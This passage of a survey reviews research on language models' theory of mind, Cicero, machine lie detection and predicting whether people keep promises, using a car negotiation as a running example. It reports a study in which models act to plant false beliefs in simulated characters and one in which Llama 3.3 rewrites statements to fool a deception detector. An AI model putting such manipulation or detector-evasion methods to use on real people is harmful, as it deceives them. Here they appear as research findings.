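*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the machine is uncertain only about which utility function a person has, and takes for granted that the person has one. This seems right as a description of the mathematics. If a buyer has no settled view on price until someone asks, the agent has no existing number to find, and the way it asks may help create one. None of this protects the seller, because the buyer's agent can use the same methods to infer the seller's goal, but its objective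 doesn't include helping her achieve it.

### Language models and questions about minds

A language model learns to predict text, much of which people wrote while trying to achieve something. It can often name the goal behind a message, even though it has no built-in list of goals or planner. If a user writes that their flight leaves at six and the taxi hasn't come, a model will usually suggest other ways to get to the airport.

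Researchers mostly study this ability with tests of theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predict their actions from them. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look, the test-taker has to use her false belief that the marble is still in the basket, instead of its real location.

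*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes early work in which Kosinski used 40 false-belief tasks and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites Ullman's reply that trivial changes to such tasks made the models fail. The stories in these tasks are also famous enough to appear in training data, so models might answer correctly from memory.

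Tong and colleagues built a broader test with 8,513 items covering 46 kinds of task, and ran 22 models on it. Models from the Llama-2 series (2023) scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max (both 2025) scored above 80%. On the older kinds of task, scores clustered between 90% and 100%, so these tasks no longer distinguish the best models from one another. The exception was questions about what another person can see from where they stand. The median score on these was about 20%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. GPT-5.1 helped write the items, which may have affected its score.

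High scores on such questions don't guarantee that a model will use the answer. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories written with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers ask whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once she has paid, whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. A later version of the study includes GPT-5.

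| Model | Is the character aware? | What will they do next? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores below 50% point to a systematic mistake. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox but can't see the venomous snake inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, as if the neighbour knew about the snake. A model that made this mistake about a used car would expect buyers to turn the car down because of faults they can't see.

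Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) of its own answer about awareness raised its accuracy from 67% to 97% on predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judging it. With the same reminder, GPT-4o still reached only 42% on judging. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. It recognised the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, or 63.2% with a reminder. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% for recognition and 38.5% for prediction with the same model and stories, so how researchers word the questions and score the answers can change a result by about ten points.

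*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three explanations for the gap: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted, or it represents other people's beliefs without connecting them to its choice of action. The success of reminders suggests that models often don't use abilities they have. They may use them only when a passage looks like a theory-of-mind problem, which a negotiation over a car does not. But reminders also do part of the reasoning for the model. Saxena and colleagues therefore conclude only that ordinary testing understates what models can achieve, and some errors remained whatever help they gave.

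### Using the knowledge in interaction

Tests published in 2026 go further by making success depend on what a model does. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, one might play a surgeon and the other a chef, with the words "scalpel", "whisk", "knife" and "time". If both know each other's profession, the natural choice is "knife", which suits both. If only the surgeon knows the other's profession, both should choose "whisk", since the chef has no reason to think of surgery. If neither knows, the best choice is the neutral word "time".

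Rocca and colleagues had 14 models play 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) chose the expected word nearly every time when one or both players knew the other's profession. Most of the other models, which were smaller, did so in about 20–30% of games when only one player knew. When neither knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the word lists, which may have made its partner's choices easier to guess.

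*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) put models in a simulated house where each controlled a character with private information and a limited number of messages. On the hard tasks, none of seven frontier models completed any task three times out of three, although on average they correctly answered 45% of questions about what the other characters knew. This gap may partly reflect how the researchers generated the hard tasks, which came largely from examples that earlier models had failed. On the standard tasks, models sometimes did better at the tasks than at these questions. Gemini-Pro completed the task in 39% of its attempts but passed the questions in only 28%.

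*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to manipulation. Six models tried to give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To make Sally believe that the marble is still in the basket, for example, a model has to get her out of the room before moving the marble. The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions, to compare how well the models acted with how well they answered.

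On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) passed 81% when they were posed as questions but only 48% when it had to act. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) passed 84% and 34%, while GPT-5 did about equally well on both, at 77% and 80%. GPT-5 was also the only model to beat the human group, 40 online participants who had each passed two easy screening tasks, although its results varied more from one setting to another. Both models and people found it easier to produce true beliefs in the characters than false ones. The characters obeyed every instruction and never grew suspicious, so they were much easier to mislead than a car buyer would be.

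It is therefore no longer generally true that language models can describe minds but can't act on what they know. The gap between describing and acting depends on the model and the task, and it can still be large. The negotiating models, for example, correctly identified the other side's priorities but gained nothing from knowing them.

### Cicero and Gnomes at Night

Some systems deal with the gap by giving a language model a separate planner. The best known is Meta's Cicero, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022). In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and their promises aren't binding.

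Cicero predicted each player's next moves from the board and the conversation. A system that only imitated human players would be easy to fool, because a rival could write as if Cicero had agreed to withdraw from a territory, then attack that territory once it was empty. Cicero's planner therefore also considered which moves would serve each player's interests and adjusted its predictions accordingly. After the planner chose Cicero's moves, a language model wrote messages that fitted the plan.

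In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The scores measure the whole system's performance, much of which could be due to good tactics, so they don't show how accurately Cicero read other players' intentions.

*Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) measured that accuracy directly, in a game where nobody has a reason to lie. In Gnomes at Night, two players take turns moving one piece through a maze towards a treasure. Each sees different walls, and only one can see the treasure. The researchers used gpt-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, to give each chat message one of nine labels, such as "left", "reject" or "inquiry". A planner then chose the next move. If several moves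 looked equally good, it chose the one the human partner wanted, and if the partner refused a move, it treated that move as blocked by a wall.

In conversations between human players, the model's label matched the researchers' hand-assigned intention 74% of the time. When the model had to predict the next move directly, it was right 53% of the time. Even when a message makes a player's goal clear, the next move can remain uncertain because the path to that goal may be blocked.

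The researchers recruited 150 people to play with another person, the talking agent, or a mute version of the agent. Pairs with the talking agent needed fewer turns than pairs with the mute agent in four of the five rounds, though they were still less efficient than two people. The talking agent sent about twice as many messages as its human partner, and it sometimes recorded walls that didn't exist. In the fifth round, a long wall blocked the direct way to the treasure, and human pairs did far better than pairs with either agent. Chen and colleagues suspect this maze required partners to plan several moves ahead together, while their labels could express only one move. A follow-up, *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (2024), presents a method that lets players communicate several steps at once, and tests it in simulations between agents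 and with human partners.

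## Machine lie detection from words, voice and face

The players of Gnomes at Night had no reason to mislead each other, so the agent could trust their messages. An agent buying a used car can't, because the seller gains if it believes a false "final offer". To judge whether a statement is true, researchers have trained classifiers on examples of truths and lies, or simply asked a general language model. Trained classifiers are right about three times in four on average, but they have mostly been tested on statements from the same dataset they learned from. Language models with no special training often do little better than people.

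### Two routes to a verdict

To train a classifier, researchers collect statements that they know or assume to be true or false. Software turns each statement into numbers. For text, these might be counts of pronouns and place names, or an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. For video, they might describe the movements of facial muscles, the direction of gaze and the sound of the voice. A learning algorithm then looks for the combination of numbers that best separates the lies from the truths. The classifier gives each new statement a score, which a cut-off turns into a verdict. If researchers instead fine-tune a language model, which means continuing its training on the labelled statements, they don't have to choose which features to measure.

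The algorithm will use any difference between the two sets of examples, whether or not it has to do with lying. If the liars in the training videos all sat in a darker room, a classifier could score well by measuring the light.

Researchers can ask a language model whether a person is lying without giving it any labelled statements, although some put a few in the prompt as examples. The model receives the statement or recording and answers with a word such as "truthful" or "deceptive", sometimes with a reason. This approach fails mainly because a model may favour one answer whatever the evidence, and a small change in the instruction can make it favour the other.

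### What trained classifiers achieve

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of research on detecting lies from text. It covered 289 reports describing 6,136 classifiers, and pooled the accuracy of 3,653 of them from 97 datasets. Their average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted so that guessing would score 50%. The literature search ended in March 2025, so it missed the newest models.

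They infer a ceiling of 70–75% because quite different methods reach similar accuracy. People who score statements by hand with structured checklists are right about 70% of the time, and interviews designed to make lying mentally harder give 71% accuracy. More complex software has hardly helped. Fine-tuned transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simple statistical models. Large language models, which researchers mostly prompted rather than trained, were 1.2 points less accurate.

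The review shows that newer methods have brought little improvement on the data researchers use. It gives weaker support for calling the average a "ceiling", since some classifiers exceed 90% on some datasets.

As with human judges, most of the statements a classifier flags as lies are true when lies are rare. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 74.4% of both truths and lies, and one statement in ten is a lie. Out of 1,000 statements, it flags 74 of the 100 lies and 230 of the 900 truths, so about 24% of the flagged statements are lies. That is twice the figure for unaided people. But after a flag, a car buyer who had thought there was a 10% chance of a bluff would raise that only to 24%, still far below the 56% needed to justify refusing the $9,000 offer. Real classifiers also adapted poorly to lopsided data. Where nine statements in ten belonged to one class, Loconte and colleagues estimate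 an accuracy of 83.6%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 90%.

They blame the ceiling largely on the data. Only 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could fully check, such as descriptions of a video. In 38%, researchers told participants to lie or be honest and had to trust that they did. In another 26%, researchers inferred the labels from court decisions, the impressions of human raters, who are poor at spotting lies, or other indirect evidence. The range of lies was also narrow. About 64% of reports dealt with fabrication, although everyday lies are often small untruths inside a mostly honest account, and 42% dealt with fake reviews.

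About a quarter of the reports use the same collection of hotel reviews. Its genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, while paid online workers wrote the fake ones. A classifier that separates them may therefore have learned to distinguish travellers from paid writers, which would not help it detect lies told by other people.

Video datasets have similar problems. *Experimental economics for machine learning* (Bershadskyy, Dinges and colleagues, 2024) examined six commonly used datasets. In three, the researchers knew the truth, but the speakers apparently had nothing to gain by lying. In the other three, the researchers could not be certain who was lying.

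Their own experiment supplies both the truth and a motive. Each participant rolled a die while one camera recorded it, then reported the number to an experimenter by video chat. A report of one to five earned that many euros, and a report of six earned nothing, so someone who rolled a six could gain €5 by saying "five". Nobody told the participants to lie, and they did so much as people had in an earlier version without the cameras. An algorithm that analysed the webcam video identified lies and truths with 67% accuracy. (A text classifier that other researchers built for *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* also reached 67%.)

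The die makes this one of the more trustworthy results, because the labels don't depend on anyone saying whether they lied. But the result covers only one short lie, told for a few euros in front of a good camera. A seller who has practised her "final offer" on several buyers might look quite different.

### What happens when the dataset changes

Most published scores come from testing a classifier on statements held back from its own training dataset. Only 24% of the classifiers in Loconte and colleagues' review were tested on a separate dataset. Their accuracy fell by 4.7 points on average, and some fell to chance. The average may include many tests on closely related material, and someone using a detector in a new setting can't count on so small a drop.

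In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a small Google language model, on three datasets: 2,500 opinions on subjects such as abortion, 5,506 accounts of real or invented experiences, and 1,640 statements about plans. The model beat earlier systems when its training data included the same kind of statement as the test, but not when they trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third.

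This is partly because some cues reversed between opinions and plans. True opinions averaged 67 words and false ones 51, so a classifier could learn to label longer statements as true. But true statements about plans averaged 47 words and false ones 54, so the same rule would tend to get them backwards. Concrete language was also a sign of lying in opinions but of truth in plans.

Cues can also reverse between cultures. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) surveys earlier research and reports that liars in individualistic cultures say "I" less often, while those in collectivist cultures say it more. Honest people speaking a second language may also give short, simple accounts that resemble lies. A detector that works for native English speakers could therefore falsely accuse other speakers more often.

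Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that much of the reported success comes from flaws in how researchers collected the data. To test this, they asked people to argue for a given claim and separately asked what they believed. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer did not believe the claim, whether or not it was true. This separates lying from factual error, which other datasets often mix together. In two of their three collections, they asked about beliefs both before and after the writing, in case people talked themselves into a new opinion.

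Classifiers and language models that did well on some older datasets performed near chance on these arguments. None of the usual verbal cues correlated meaningfully with deception. In the older datasets, some cues did, but only weakly, and the useful cues differed between datasets.

That is strong evidence against a universal verbal sign of lying, though the task may make lies seem harder to detect than they are. Someone who argues an assigned side on request may not feel that they are deceiving anyone, while a person hiding a theft must invent more and has more to fear. The result is more relevant to lies that endorse a claim than to false alibis.

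Detectors that use faces and voices also tend to do poorly on recordings unlike their training data. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams trained detectors on courtroom clips, two laboratory datasets and a talk-show game, then classified recordings from other sources. The first test set was 382 clips from a British comedy game show. In the final ranking, the top team of 18 reached 71.35% accuracy, but the next two reached only about 57%.

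Even the 57% overstates what those two systems could do. The competition also reported an F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms. The winner scored 64 out of 100, while the second and third teams scored 8 and 11. Scores that low suggest their systems put nearly every clip in the same class.

The winning team combined the two approaches. Its software measured facial movements such as blinking and the raising of the lip corners, then described them in words, for example as "clearly active". A language model used the descriptions to estimate states such as mental effort and suppressed emotion, and a trained network took those estimates as input along with other features. This may be a sensible way to use a language model when labelled videos are scarce, but one winning entry does not show that it will work elsewhere.

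### Asking a language model to judge

The first chatbots given this test judged most statements true. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) compared nearly 1,000 judgments from people and from three systems of that time, including GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4. People judged 59–64% of the statements true, depending on the instructions, and were right 50–53% of the time. The models judged 67–99% true. With a neutral instruction, they correctly identified nearly all the truths but only about 1% of the lies. Telling them that half the statements were lies raised the share of lies they identified to 45%.

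Results from a year or two later were more mixed. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are less likely to judge a text truthful. Eight models each judged the same 200 hotel reviews under three different instructions, making 4,800 judgments in total. Six of the models formed pairs from the same company. The table shows their results with a neutral instruction and with one that mentioned that the text might be deceptive.

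| Model | Accuracy, neutral | Judged true, neutral | Accuracy, deception mentioned | Judged true, deception mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 67.0% | 57.5% | 74.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 94.5% | 55.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 69.5% | 66.5% | 59.5% | 29.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.5% | 79.5% | 58.5% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 52.5% | 92.5% | 61.0% | 69.0% |
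| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.0% | 60.0% | 50.5% | 53.5% |

Across all three instructions, the reasoning models judged 59% of reviews true and the others 71%. Only two of the three pairs of models show this difference, as DeepSeek's reasoning model judged more reviews true than its ordinary one. On average, o3 judged 54.5% of reviews true and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 44.8%, both below the range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people, so Barkett and colleagues' claim that reasoning models remain more truth-biased than people is too general.

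Mentioning deception made Claude 3.7 Sonnet call 71% of the reviews fake, up from 33.5%, and lowered its accuracy by ten points. The same change made o3 more accurate. The high scores may also partly reflect memory, because the reviews have been online since 2011. Barkett and colleagues accept that the models probably encountered them in training but think the effect is negligible.

The same model can label most speakers truthful on one kind of material and most of them liars on another. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports twelve studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model that could process sound and video. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, on people describing their feelings about friends, and it labelled 72% of those speakers truthful. When it judged people whom an interviewer had questioned about cheating in a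 game, it labelled more than three-quarters of them liars. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Giving the model a persona, such as an FBI agent or a student, made no meaningful difference.

The lowest score in these studies was 15.9%, by Gemini 1.5 Flash on interviews where people are right more than 70% of the time. A model can score far below chance if it is strongly biased toward calling speakers liars and few of them are lying. With the hit rates that Higley reports, a model would be right about 53% of the time if half the speakers were lying, but only 26% of the time if one in ten were, because it would accuse most of the honest speakers. Gemini 1.5 Flash would have been harmful as a screening tool, but its score does not mean that it had learned to tell lies from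 truths and then reversed the answers.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) reports the most informative newer test. It used two models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the older GPT-4o and Llama 3. The 700 statements were transcripts and reviews from five datasets, including the hotel reviews, courtroom clips and cheating interviews.

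Markowitz and Levine also tested whether expert knowledge would help. They gave the models the main principles of one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, the models also received relevant passages from that theory's literature, which the theorists had helped choose where possible. This produced 39,200 judgments.

Overall accuracy was 54.6%, almost exactly the human average. The passages made no difference to accuracy. Accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59% depending on the theory, but the share of statements judged true ranged from 32% to 88%. Models following truth-default theory judged nearly all statements true, while those following the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details that someone could check, judged most statements false. The theories mainly affected which answer the models gave when the text contained little useful evidence.

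Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also the most likely to judge a statement true. Stronger models released since then may do better on statements that contain contradictions or implausible claims, but the results so far give little reason to expect improvement on short, plausible lies that the models cannot check.

### Text, voice and video compared

A person's voice and face may contain evidence that a transcript lacks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) compares lie detection from text with detection that uses voice and face. It uses three datasets: 121 clips from real trials, 320 videos of people describing someone they liked or disliked, and 1,600 hotel reviews. About half the items in each dataset are lies. The table gives the accuracy of some of the systems tested.

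| System and input | Trials | Descriptions of people | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained, text | 76.3% | 67.9% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1, trained, text | 69.6% | 57.7% | 92.3% |
| Convolutional network, trained, video | 82.1% | 54.1% | – |
| Convolutional network, trained, text, sound and video | 83.5% | 60.4% | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted with examples, text | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| MERaLiON-AudioLLM, prompted, sound | 66.9% | 49.1% | – |
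| Qwen2-VL, prompted, video | 51.2% | 50.3% | – |

Video appears to be the best evidence in the trials, though it is almost worthless in the descriptions. Miah and colleagues suggest that witnesses show unrehearsed signs of lying, while people who lie on instruction can control their expressions. This may be true, but other features of the trial dataset could also raise the score. It contains only 56 speakers, so a video system could learn to recognise faces if clips of the same person appeared in both training and testing. With 121 clips, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

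The trial clips are labelled by verdict, so a statement counts as a lie if the defendant was found guilty. If a jury wrongly convicted an honest defendant, the dataset records their true statement as false. A classifier could then score well by learning what sort of person juries convict. An accuracy of 83% on the trial clips is therefore weak evidence that software can detect lies from a face.

The prompted video models missed much of what was on the screen. One described a woman as calm, with "minimal hand gestures", although the dataset's annotations recorded complex hand movements. This is partly because the prompted models processed few frames, in one case 16 for a whole video, while the trained networks used ten per second. The prompted models had also been trained to describe scenes and objects, but not brief expressions.

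Language models that read transcripts used cues people often mention, such as vagueness, hesitation and lack of detail, but they applied them too widely. Llama 3.1 cited vagueness in the descriptions of people 16 times and labelled the speaker deceptive each time, but 11 of those speakers were honest. People are often vague in casual conversation. Asking the models to explain their verdicts did not consistently make them more accurate.

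Some systems try to fix these weaknesses through training. *DeceptionX* (2026) argues that general models give false or superficial judgments because they lack detailed instruction in subtle cues, and adds a dataset that teaches them to observe, reason and summarise. *ThinkDeception* (2026) trains a model to reason about mismatches between face and voice. *DecepGPT* (2026) introduces 1,695 recordings from outside the laboratory and reports the best results so far within and across datasets. Written reasons make it easier for an investigator to check what a system relied on, but they can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. Accuracy on new speakers and settings therefore matters more than how sensible the explanation sounds.

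### Rewriting a statement to fool a detector

The tests above assume that liars write their own statements and don't know about the detector. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone rewrites a statement to change the verdict. The detector was a fine-tuned language model that distinguished real from invented personal stories with 78% accuracy. People and Llama 3.3 (a 2024 model) each tried to make lies look true and truths look false without changing the meaning. They had up to ten attempts per story and received the detector's score after each one.

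| Rewriter | Lies that passed as truths | Truths that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

People changed the text in the direction that theories of deception predict. They removed details of place, time and sensation and added words about thinking to make a story look false, and did the opposite to make it look true. This fits Hartwig and Bond's conclusion that people have a fairly good sense of the cues to deception, even if they can't name them. Llama 3.3 made much the same changes whether it was supposed to make a story look true or false, and the detector happened to treat those changes as signs of truthfulness.

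Pfründer and colleagues then asked Llama 3.3 to paraphrase each story once, with no mention of lying. This made 35.4% of the lies pass as truths, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt when the model was told to fool the detector. Some lies were bound to pass after paraphrasing, because the researchers had selected stories that the detector classified correctly and confidently, and any change would tend to lower its confidence. Rewriting to fool the detector still worked considerably better than plain paraphrasing.

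The study tested attacks on one detector, and the rewriters could see its scores, which a liar usually can't. The paraphrasing result doesn't depend on seeing the scores, however. Many people already use a language model to polish or translate what they write. If a car seller does this to fix her grammar, a detector like this one may become more likely to rate what she writes as truthful, even if she doesn't know the buyer is using a detector.

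### What an accuracy ceiling would mean

If accuracy does stop at about 75%, one possible explanation is that the words contain too little information to separate liars from honest people, in which case better software would not help. Another is that the information is there but researchers lack the data to find or measure it.

Wrong labels alone can make a good detector look less accurate than it is. Suppose 10% of the labels in a test are wrong and a classifier is right 80% of the time. Its output matches the label when both are right, in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, and when both are wrong, in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of cases. The reported accuracy would be 74%, and even a perfect detector would score only 90%.

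But bad data can also make a detector look better than it is, as the hotel reviews probably do. In Loconte and colleagues' analysis, accuracy was about 5 points lower with labels that researchers inferred from sources such as verdicts than with labels they could verify, and about 6 points higher with labels that depended on participants following instructions. Verifying every statement might therefore lower the average. These comparisons are rough, because studies with different kinds of label also differ in other ways. The predicted accuracy for the least reliable labels is 13%, far below chance, which Loconte and colleagues attribute to such differences.

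So far, the evidence seems stronger for the view that lying produces only weak signals. Hartwig and Bond found that even the best combination of cues predicts lying poorly, and later methods for representing text have added only a few points of accuracy. Giving language models expert theories did not make them more accurate. The arguments that Velutharambath and colleagues collected lacked the most obvious artefacts and contained almost no detectable signs of lying.

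Some cues may still be useful within a single setting. Length and concreteness point towards truth in some datasets and towards lying in others, which suggests that a general detector misses signals because they cancel out. An insurer with thousands of investigated claims might train a classifier that works well on its own customers but not elsewhere. It would need to keep checking the classifier against new investigations, because fraudsters change their stories.

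Loconte and colleagues propose a way to test whether the accuracy of lie detection from text is limited by the training data or by the words themselves. Researchers would combine their datasets into one large multilingual collection, train a single model on it, and freeze the model before testing it on newly collected statements. The data would have been the limit if accuracy kept rising as the collection grew and its labels improved, whereas a plateau would probably mean that the words don't contain enough information to identify lies more accurately.

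A seller who is bluffing and a seller who means it can both write, "This is my final offer." A detector that uses only those words must give both sellers the same score, so it would need other evidence to tell them apart.

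## Predicting whether people keep promises and carry out threats

A promise to split on *Golden Balls* is weak evidence of what a contestant will do, because nearly every contestant makes it. Suppose 95% of contestants who split say "I'll split" beforehand, and so do 90% of those who steal. Hearing the promise would lower the chance that a contestant will steal only from 46% to 45%. If a contestant didn't make the promise, the chance would rise to 63%, but only about 7% of contestants would fail to make it.

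To predict whether someone will keep their word, an AI system has to find something that differs between people who do and people who don't. That difference may be in how they phrase the promise or in what they stand to gain by breaking it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. Cheap talk can still be informative when people want the same thing. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, so if one signals the other to go first, the other can believe the signal. But the car seller wants the buyer to think her price is final whether or not it is, so the buyer has much less reason to believe her.

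A costly signal is an act that is more expensive for someone who is bluffing than for someone who is not. Suppose the seller takes down her advertisement for a week. The delay costs her $100 if she is in no hurry, but $600 if her rent is due on Friday. If the delay persuades the buyer to pay $400 more, a patient seller gains $300 and a desperate one loses $200. Since only a patient seller would benefit, taking down the advertisement gives the buyer evidence that she can wait.

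The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers can gain by giving up their freedom to back down. For example, someone selling a car might leave it with her brother, tell him to refuse anything below $9,000, and board a long flight. The buyer then needs to find out whether the brother has those instructions, which is easier than judging the seller's sincerity.

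In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways that governments signal resolve. A leader who "ties hands" does something that will hurt them only if they back down, such as making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. A leader who "sinks costs" spends money that is gone whether or not they back down, for instance by mobilising troops. Mobilising may cost a bluffer just as much, but a government that cares little about the dispute won't think it worth the money. The seller ties her hands if she tells all her friends that she would never take less than $9,000, while the week without an advertisement is a sunk cost.

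Breaking a promise can also bother the person who made it, even if nobody else can see that. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy point out that a promise is cheap talk only for people who don't mind lying. If enough people do mind, a promise becomes informative, especially one so explicit that breaking it would clearly be a lie.

### What gave the *Golden Balls* contestants away

On *Golden Balls*, a contestant who steals wins the whole prize instead of half if the other contestant splits, and loses nothing by stealing if the other contestant steals. Someone who cared only about money would have no reason to split, yet 54% of contestants did.

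Serra-Garcia and Gneezy trained their algorithm on 302 of the 430 contestants and tested it on the other 128. The algorithm combined many decision trees, which sort contestants by yes-or-no questions such as whether they are over a certain age. It used age, gender, the prize, measurements of the face and gaze, the transcript, and the pitch and loudness of the voice. It correctly predicted what 84 of the 128 would do, or 65.6%, compared with 53.5% for the 615 human viewers. The algorithm's figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way because the test was so small. A simpler statistical model did about as well.

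The algorithm wrongly predicted that 19 contestants would split and 25 would steal. If 46% of the test group stole, as in the full sample, it was right about roughly 40 of the 59 who stole and wrong about 25 of the 69 who split.

The table shows how some features were related to stealing among all 430 contestants. Every row except the one for the promise compares contestants above the median with those below it.

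| Feature | Difference in how often contestants stole |
|---|---|
| Made an explicit, unconditional promise to split | 43% less often |
| Older | 30% less often |
| Happier expression | 10% less often |
| Looked left more | 16% more often |
| Angrier expression | 18% more often |
| Larger prize | 19% more often |
| More positive wording | 33% more often |

Nearly everyone claimed they would split, but how they said it mattered a good deal. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite an earlier study of the show, by Turmunkh and colleagues (2019), which found that contestants were more likely to steal if they used statements they could later reinterpret as true. We would expect this if many people are willing to take the money but dislike telling an outright lie. Friendly language pointed the other way, perhaps because it misleads without committing the speaker to anything.

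The facial and vocal cues look less dependable. Contestants with sadder faces stole slightly more often, but once the algorithm took the other features into account, it treated sadness as a sign of splitting. The link between loudness and the contestant's choice also reversed. A cue that reverses when other features are included may not work on another show, let alone in a car sale. Human viewers who watched the clips without sound predicted no better than chance (AUC 0.49).

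### Showing people the prediction

A more accurate algorithm helps people only if they use its advice. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed 597 online participants the same 20 clips. Two of the three groups saw flags on four clips, two marking the contestant as very likely to steal and two as very unlikely to. Three of the four flags were right, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. One of the two groups saw each flag before the clip, and the other saw it after the clip, when giving an answer.

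| | No flags | Flag after the clip | Flag before the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" clips | 37.4% | 36.3% | 26.7% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" clips | 43.7% | 52.5% | 64.7% |
| Correct guesses, "very unlikely" clips | 62.7% | 62.6% | 66.6% |
| Correct guesses, "very likely" clips | 40.7% | 46.9% | 60.9% |

Both flagged groups had the same information by the time they answered, so the order should not have mattered. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. On this account, people who read "very likely to steal" before a clip watch it for signs of guilt, while people who see the flag afterwards defend the opinion they have already formed. Among those who saw the flags first, 71% said they had relied on the algorithm at least partly,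 compared with 35% of those who saw them afterwards. The two groups thought the flags about equally accurate and spent about as long on each clip, so the early flags don't seem to have simply saved people the effort of watching.

The table slightly overstates the benefit of early flags, because the group that saw them early happened to be about three points more accurate even on clips without flags. That group was right about only 64% of the flagged clips, and would have scored 75% on them by following every flag and ignoring the contestants. A buyer's agent that warned "probably bluffing" before the buyer read the seller's message would influence the buyer more than one that warned afterwards, presumably even when the warning was wrong.

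### Why broken promises are harder to foresee

Among the algorithm's most confident predictions, 79% of predicted splits and 64% of predicted steals were correct. Part of this gap comes from the base rate, since a random guess of "split" is right 54% of the time and a random guess of "steal" 46%. The algorithm therefore improved on guessing by 25 percentage points for predicted splits and 18 for predicted steals.

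A language model showed the same pattern more strongly. *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann) gave GPT-5 and paid human forecasters the same transcripts of what players said before three laboratory games. GPT-5 predicted the players' choices more accurately than the people did, and it did best when the players' interests were aligned and both could speak. Its advantage came almost entirely from predicting the choices of players who cooperated. Neither GPT-5 nor the people were good at predicting when a player would defect, or break off cooperation for their own gain.

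GPT-5 may simply have predicted cooperation more often. The conference abstract doesn't give separate hit rates for people who cooperated and people who didn't, so it can't rule this out. The abstract does show that transcripts contain useful information that human forecasters miss, at least about people who intend to cooperate.

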